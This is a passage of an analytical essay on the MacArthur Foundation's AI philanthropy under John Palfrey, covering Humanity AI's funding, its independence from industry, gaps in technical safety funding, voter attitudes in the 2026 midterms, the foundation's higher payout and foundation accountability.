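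MacArthur is also building its own programme, AI Opportunity. It is a Big Bet, the foundation's name for a large grant programme focused on one problem. MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity* describes a focus on jobs and the economy, especially for young people in Chicago, and on AI tools for nonprofits. The description gives no budget, and in early 2026 the foundation was still recruiting a director and working out a strategy. The director will serve for an initial five years and help plan the pooled fund's grants, according to NextBillion's *Director, AI Opportunity*.

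Of these sums, only the $10 million in the table is clearly MacArthur's own. It is about 2.5 percent of the roughly $400 million the foundation must spend each year, but MacArthur also funds AI work through Sears's programme and contributes to the coalitions. MacArthur and its partners called Humanity AI's $500 million "new investments", but did not publish each member's share or say how much they would have given to AI anyway.

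A foundation with a fixed budget also has to take the money for a new grant from something else. The MacArthur Foundation started AI Opportunity as its earlier Big Bets were ending, including nuclear risk in 2023 and climate in 2026. Palfrey used those two problems in *Dædalus* as examples of what AI might help solve. MacArthur has since decided to increase its giving through 2028, which eases the trade-off, but the increase is not specifically for AI.

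### Scale and influence

Spread over five years, Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, or an average of $10 million from each member. By the standards of charity this is substantial. A group including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group promised $1 billion in July 2025 to develop AI tools for public defenders, social workers and similar professions, but over 15 years, which is about $67 million a year. (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) covers both efforts.)

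Humanity AI is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Venture investors put a record $510 billion into start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures quoted in AI Rundown (2026), an investment newsletter. At that rate, they take less than an hour to invest as much as Humanity AI plans to give away in an average year. The $510 billion covers start-ups of every kind, so it overstates investment in AI start-ups, but it leaves out what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend from their own revenue. Together AI alone, which rents out computing power for AI, raised $800 million in one week, more than Humanity AI plans to give away in five years.

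Palfrey acknowledged in an interview for Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* that MacArthur could put all its assets ($9 billion, according to the article) into AI and still spend far less than AI companies and their investors. Venture investors would match that sum in a little over three days. He hopes that ten foundations with different interests can achieve more by sharing what they learn.

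The comparison with investment also makes the foundations look weaker than they are. Most of the industry's money pays for chips, buildings and salaries, not for influencing legislators. Even the largest technology companies report spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on federal lobbying, so $100 million a year for research and advocacy is not trivial by comparison. But US tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so a foundation can pay for the research behind a bill much more easily than for the campaign to pass it.

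A small grant could have a large effect by paying for information or skills, but only if somebody with more power uses them. Lawmakers often rely on the industry for technical advice, and AI Now gives them another source. A reporter supported by the Pulitzer Center can reveal a harm that a company would prefer to hide, and other newspapers, courts and regulators can then act on it at no cost to the funder. At its launch, Humanity AI also planned to fund the Berkeley Labor Center, which measures how AI affects workers and trains union organisers, so that unions can bargain over its use.

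There is little evidence that this has worked. Sears wrote that President Biden's 2023 executive order went a long way toward addressing civil and human rights concerns that researchers and advocates had raised for years. This fits the theory, but Sears's programme funds such people, and the match between their concerns and the order does not prove that they caused it. Even if they did, President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

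Humanity AI's grants are too recent to judge. In TechStuff's *You Didn't Get a Vote on AI's Future* (2026), a podcast interview in June, Palfrey and Michele Jawando, who leads Omidyar Network, discussed what success would look like. The grant announcements give amounts and purposes, but no targets. MacArthur designs a separate evaluation for each of its programmes, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*. For AI, counting reports and meetings would reveal little. A better test is whether a lawmaker, regulator or company did something differently because of a grantee's work. This is hard to establish, but drafts, testimony and court filings often show where an idea came from.

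### Independence from the industry

If the purpose of the money is to support voices independent of AI companies, it matters where the money comes from. Several members of Humanity AI owe their wealth to technology. Omidyar Network's money comes from the founder of eBay, the Packard Foundation's from a founder of Hewlett-Packard, and the Kapor Foundation's from the founder of the software company Lotus. None of these fortunes depends on weak rules for AI, and a donor who understands the industry may be a better critic of it. Mozilla is a harder case because its foundation owns the maker of the Firefox browser, which earns most of its revenue from Google for making Google the default search engine.

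Current AI has closer ties to the industry, because its core partners include Google and Salesforce along with MacArthur. Its public supporters at the launch included Fidji Simo, then the head of Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, has described the backers as "not investors, they're funders", The Next Web reported. Funders get no financial return, but they can still have influence, and a company can benefit from deciding which public tools exist. That risk is tolerable when the money pays for a language dataset that everybody can use, but it would be serious if Current AI's grants for auditing AI systems paid for audits of Google's systems.

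One of Humanity AI's pooled grants raises a similar question. Partnership on AI (2026), which received $500,000, brings companies together with charities and academics to write guidance on responsible AI. Such a forum can be useful, but it is not independent of the industry in the way AI Now is.

MacArthur's own investments create a less visible conflict. Large technology companies make up so much of the stock market that MacArthur's endowment of about $8 billion, if at all diversified, almost certainly gains when they do. The foundation would then have more to give away when the companies its grantees criticise do well. The effect on any one grant is probably negligible, since no single company determines the endowment's value. Still, Palfrey faults AI companies for their incentives, and the *Dædalus* essay does not discuss how foundations invest. MacArthur could answer the objection by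 publishing its technology holdings and a policy on them.

These conflicts look small compared with those created by AI companies' own giving. OpenAI's charitable arm gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, after a first round of the same size in 2025, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The latest round was several times what Humanity AI's pooled fund had awarded by then, and it went to some of the same fields, including journalism and the arts. Recipients can spend the money as they like and need not use OpenAI's products. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a local newspaper that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its coverage of OpenAI. Funders who do not depend on AI companies become more valuable as those companies give more to charity.

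### Technical safety research

Funders who specialise in AI safety have a different objection. Many of them, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), prioritise technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They argue that good rules on copyright or hiring will not matter much if nobody can control a very capable system. Few people are qualified to do this research, so an extra grant may make more difference there than in areas that many foundations already support.

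Palfrey could reply that AI companies already pay for alignment research and have the best access to the models, but have no reason to pay for their critics. A technical solution also needs a law or some other pressure to make companies use it. These are good reasons not to spend everything on alignment, but they do not justify leaving out technical work, and Humanity AI's grants contain little of it. The examples under "security" at its launch were driverless cars and automated lending decisions, and the $10 million open call does not include security. One of the closest things to technical work is Partnership on AI's plan to assess AI agents early in their development.

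This is hard to reconcile with Palfrey's call for outside verification, which depends on methods that researchers have not yet developed. The companies have a conflict of interest in developing them, and he says government agencies often lack the skill. By his reasoning, a foundation should fund this work.

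## Foundations, citizens and democratic control of AI

Palfrey wants foundations to pay for independent experts, but he thinks citizens should decide what AI becomes, an idea that connects his writing on AI with his writing on democracy. In his annual president's essay, *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future*, Palfrey (2026) recalls a seminar called "Hacking" that he taught when he ran a school. He and twelve students studied famous data leaks, and he hoped they would remember that "what exists today is not inevitable".

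He applies the same lesson to democracy, where people are "not passive observers" but players with a stake in the result. He thinks many of the systems they depend on, including those that keep them informed, are failing. In his view, polarisation makes it hard for people to talk to each other, censorship hides the truth, and AI threatens to destroy more jobs and lives than it improves. He writes that AI often feels like something that happens to people, but "we are its designers, users, creators, and architects." People can accept whichever algorithm wins by being the most addictive or profitable, or they can build tools that serve everybody.

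The "we" who shape AI includes both an engineer who trains a frontier model and a pensioner who asks it for a recipe, but the engineer has far more influence. Human choices could determine everything about AI, yet most people would have no control over it if only a few made those choices. In *Dædalus*, Palfrey called the concentration of power in a few states and companies a pressing issue, but he set it aside. His argument therefore depends on institutions that can act on the wishes of many people to limit the power of a few.

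Palfrey's *Returning to Fundamental Truths, Building an Inclusive Future* (2025) came closer to describing such institutions. He wrote that people can be AI's "governors" as well as its users and inventors, and that the people a system affects should help decide how others use it. He mentioned disabled people and the poorly paid workers whose hidden labour AI relies on. He also suggested barriers between AI systems, and between them and the physical world, to keep the systems under control as they become more powerful. But unless the people affected can refuse a system, they are only being consulted, and Palfrey did not say who would give them that power.

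### Local news and the freedom to give

Most of Palfrey's practical work for democracy has concerned the press. His 2024 president's essay, *Building Trust and Strengthening Democracy*, argued that local news brings communities together, encourages people to take part in civic life, gives them a shared understanding of events and holds the powerful to account. In an earlier essay, *Inviting in Philanthropy to Strengthen Local News and Democracy*, he reported that a fifth of Americans lived in "news deserts" and welcomed a plan to expand civic information instead of trying to save the old newspaper business.

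MacArthur then led the creation of Press Forward, a coalition that set out in September 2023 to put $500 million into local news over five years. Palfrey's longer-term goal was $1 billion, according to Free Press' *Major Philanthropies Announce Press Forward* (2023). Nonprofit Quarterly's *A 500 Million Pledge to Support Local News* reported that the coalition had 22 founding donors and that MacArthur pledged $150 million. By October 2026 Press Forward had 48 chapters.

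Waldman (2026), in *Community News Is the Key*, estimates that Press Forward and earlier donors have added $100 million to $200 million a year to local journalism. American newspapers' annual advertising revenue has fallen by tens of billions of dollars since 2005, so donors can replace very little of what the industry lost. Palfrey (2026), in *Collective Action for the First Amendment*, accepts that philanthropy will never be the whole answer. He wants newsrooms to have "runway, not rescue", meaning long-term funding that helps them find other income and depend less on any single funder. Press Forward itself relies on one large funder, MacArthur, which pledged 30 percent of the initial sum.

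In the same post, Palfrey praised Washington reporters for standing together when the White House barred three news outlets from its press room. He concluded that collective action works, because a president who wants to be on television needs the cameras rolling.

He had already tried to organise foundations in a similar way. In his May 2025 essay he warned that the freedoms to give, to invest and to speak were in question, by which he chiefly meant foundations' freedom to choose their causes without government interference. That April, Palfrey, Tonya Allen of the McKnight Foundation and Deepak Bhargava of the Freedom Together Foundation had launched a joint statement defending a First Amendment right to give. The three presidents advised their peers to prepare but not "obey in advance", to stand together and to give more, according to TFN, a network of funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's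 *The Foundation Leaders* (2025) compared the statement to NATO's promise that an attack on one member is an attack on all. Nearly 700 foundation leaders had signed by mid-June. The campaign, called Unite in Advance, later counted 723 organisations, according to ImpactAlpha's *Foundation leaders ‘unite in advance’ of expected attacks on spending and speaking*.

In *Democracy*, a keynote to Massachusetts funders posted in October, Palfrey (2026) urged philanthropy to choose "courage over compliance" and to speak out more loudly. He noted that attempts to limit the freedoms to give and invest had not succeeded. The joint campaign may have helped, since a foundation is harder to single out when hundreds of others have promised to defend it. But courts and the administration's other priorities could also explain the result.

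### The higher payout

In February 2025, after the Trump administration froze foreign aid and temporarily froze federal grants, Palfrey also announced that MacArthur would increase its giving by about $150 million over two years, as Fortune's *The MacArthur Foundation will increase giving by 150 million* (2025) reported. The foundation promised to pay out at least 6 percent of its assets in each of those years.

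MacArthur exceeded its 6 percent commitment in the first year. Palfrey (2026), in *Transparency for Accountability*, estimated charitable spending in 2025 at $647 million, or 7.1 percent, compared with an original budget of $457 million. The total includes $28 million of programme-related investments, such as loans and equity stakes with a charitable purpose, some of which the foundation may get back. Without them the rate was 6.8 percent, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *FAQ* (2026). The budget for 2026 is $622 million. In September Palfrey (2026), in *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*, extended the commitment for two more years, which should add about another $190 million. After that MacArthur intends to return to a target of 5.25 percent.

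Some critics wanted foundations to pay out much more. Le titled his piece *Thanks, Foundations, but 6% or Even 10% Payout is Not Enough*. Carmen Rojas, who leads the Marguerite Casey Foundation, told Newsday that foundations must choose between being charities and being "investment firms that do 5% charity work". Her foundation planned to nearly triple its grant budget in 2025, and Bhargava's foundation doubled its payout to 10 percent.

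Palfrey answers that MacArthur's founding documents require it to last forever, so that future generations can deal with problems nobody can yet foresee. That rules out spending everything, but it doesn't show that a payout of 6 percent is right. MacArthur's guidelines allow extra spending when "acting later would be acting too late", and Palfrey has said since 2025 that people must shape AI before its future "settles into place". AI alone could therefore justify a higher payout under those guidelines, but Palfrey has based each increase on the funding crisis among nonprofits.

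### Consumers and voters

A Pew survey found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Palfrey and Michele Jawando took this as a sign that more people need to get involved, according to TechStuff. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* similarly reports that 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent have negative ones.

However, people who dislike AI have little power as consumers. Many of the people AI can harm are not customers of the company responsible. A job applicant rejected by hiring software did not buy it, and a family living beside a data centre gains nothing by cancelling a chatbot subscription. Even customers struggle to judge a product's risks. Palfrey's 2010 essay showed this for website privacy notices, and the problem is worse with AI models, because even their developers do not fully understand how they work.

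Voters are a better hope. In his November post, Palfrey wrote that Americans had made clear at the midterm elections that they were worried about data centres, unchecked AI development and their jobs. There is good evidence that they were worried, but commentators disagree about whether this affected the results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the opposite view, citing exit polls in which a majority of voters said data centres were a top issue for them.

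The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). The wording probably explains the difference. Buchanan's respondents seem to have weighed AI against everything else on a list, whereas NBC let people call it important alongside other concerns. Many voters can care about AI even if very few care about it most. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

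The candidates' results are harder to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI adoption among the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning, but this proves little without the share of such supporters among the Republicans who won. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, at $72.3 million. Groups that wanted tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million of this and their opponents spent $27.9 million, so the election was not simply citizens defeating the industry's money.

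The ballot measures are much stronger evidence for Palfrey, since voters were deciding a specific question. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Hashim reports Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. Local communities have real power over the industry because a company cannot build a data centre without land, electricity and local permission. Their power resembles the reporters' power over the White House.

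A town's voters can refuse a building, but they cannot decide how a company trains a model, when it releases one or who is liable for the damage. The company may also build elsewhere, perhaps in a place that needs the money too badly to refuse. Citizens need Congress to set the binding limits Palfrey wants, and Hashim thought the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expected the winners to divide over AI because they had won on very different platforms. Voters who want "guardrails" also have not chosen between a licensing system and criminal liability, and companies and advocacy groups will work out much of that detail.

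### Who holds foundations to account

Some of those advocacy groups depend on foundations, which nobody elected. The political theorist Rob Reich made the best-known case against the power of foundations in *Just Giving* (2018), a book Palfrey cites in *Dædalus*. Reich argues that a large foundation turns private wealth into public influence with almost no accountability. A company that serves people badly can lose its customers, and a politician can lose an election, but a foundation that makes bad grants keeps its money. Its grantees know the most about its mistakes but also have the most reason to keep quiet about them. The public helps fund foundations through tax relief, and a foundation that lasts forever can impose a dead donor's wishes on later generations.

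Reich thinks foundations can justify their existence by supporting causes that the majority neglects and by trying long experiments that neither companies nor governments would risk. Some of MacArthur's AI grants meet that standard, particularly those to critics whom no company would pay.

Conservatives add that the influence is partisan. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes several of Press Forward's main funders as "left-of-center grantmakers". In 2021 JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, said that the Ford and Gates foundations and Harvard "pretend to be charities", according to the Cato Institute. Palfrey's language gives the charge some support. In his Massachusetts speech he compared the present with the American Revolution and called for "defiance over deference", and in his April essay he accused federal agents of unlawfully attacking Chicago.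 Those statements may be right, and people of any party can defend the rule of law, but a conservative taxpayer can still fairly ask why tax relief should help to support one side of so many political arguments.

MacArthur does give to some conservatives. Granted AI (2026), a company that helps charities find grants, mentions the conservative-leaning Defending Democracy Together Institute among MacArthur's democracy grantees. But the founders of the institute's sister organisation are prominent critics of Trump, so the grant is better evidence of ideological breadth than of willingness to fund the president's supporters. Better support came from Lawson Bader, who runs DonorsTrust, a fund for right-of-centre donors. On a Cato panel with Palfrey in 2026, he defended independent giving as support for people outside government circles and warned conservatives that any weapon they used against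 foundations would come back to hurt them.

In *Dædalus*, Palfrey concedes that philanthropy, like the technology industry, concentrates wealth in few hands and is "relatively unregulated", and that some of its practices have done more harm than good. His main defence is that donors hold many different views, "as in the case of elected officials". The comparison fails on accountability, because voters can remove officials but not donors. A range of opinions among rich people is also not the same as the range of public opinion. Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, asks who gets to define pluralism in *Who Is Threatening 'Philanthropic Freedom?'* (2023). Diversity does protect the public from any single donor, as Bader's argument suggests, but that protection weakens when foundations act together, as Palfrey wants them to do on AI.

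Palfrey is right that foundations lack a profit motive and have much less money than AI companies. A foundation has no shareholders to satisfy, so it has less reason to hide a danger, but it can still be wrong, without falling profits to make it change course. A more important difference, which he does not use, is that a foundation mostly pays people to make arguments that others can reject, while an AI company can release a system that affects people who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to regulate AI companies more strictly than foundations.

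Palfrey also points to participatory grantmaking, in which the people a grant affects help decide who receives it, and to shared data such as the Philanthropy Data Commons. This reply comes closest to answering Reich, but a foundation still chooses how much power to share and can take it back. MacArthur listened to its grantees before it raised its payout, but its board decided how much to spend and when the increase would end.

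Congress could set a higher minimum payout and stricter disclosure rules for every large foundation, whatever its politics. Such general rules would not let politicians punish foundations for their views, and they are compatible with Palfrey's defence of the freedom to give. On payout, however, he has only invited other foundations to follow MacArthur voluntarily. This is self-regulation, which he no longer accepts from AI companies, although it is easier to defend for foundations because a foundation that spends too little does far less damage than a company that releases a dangerous model.
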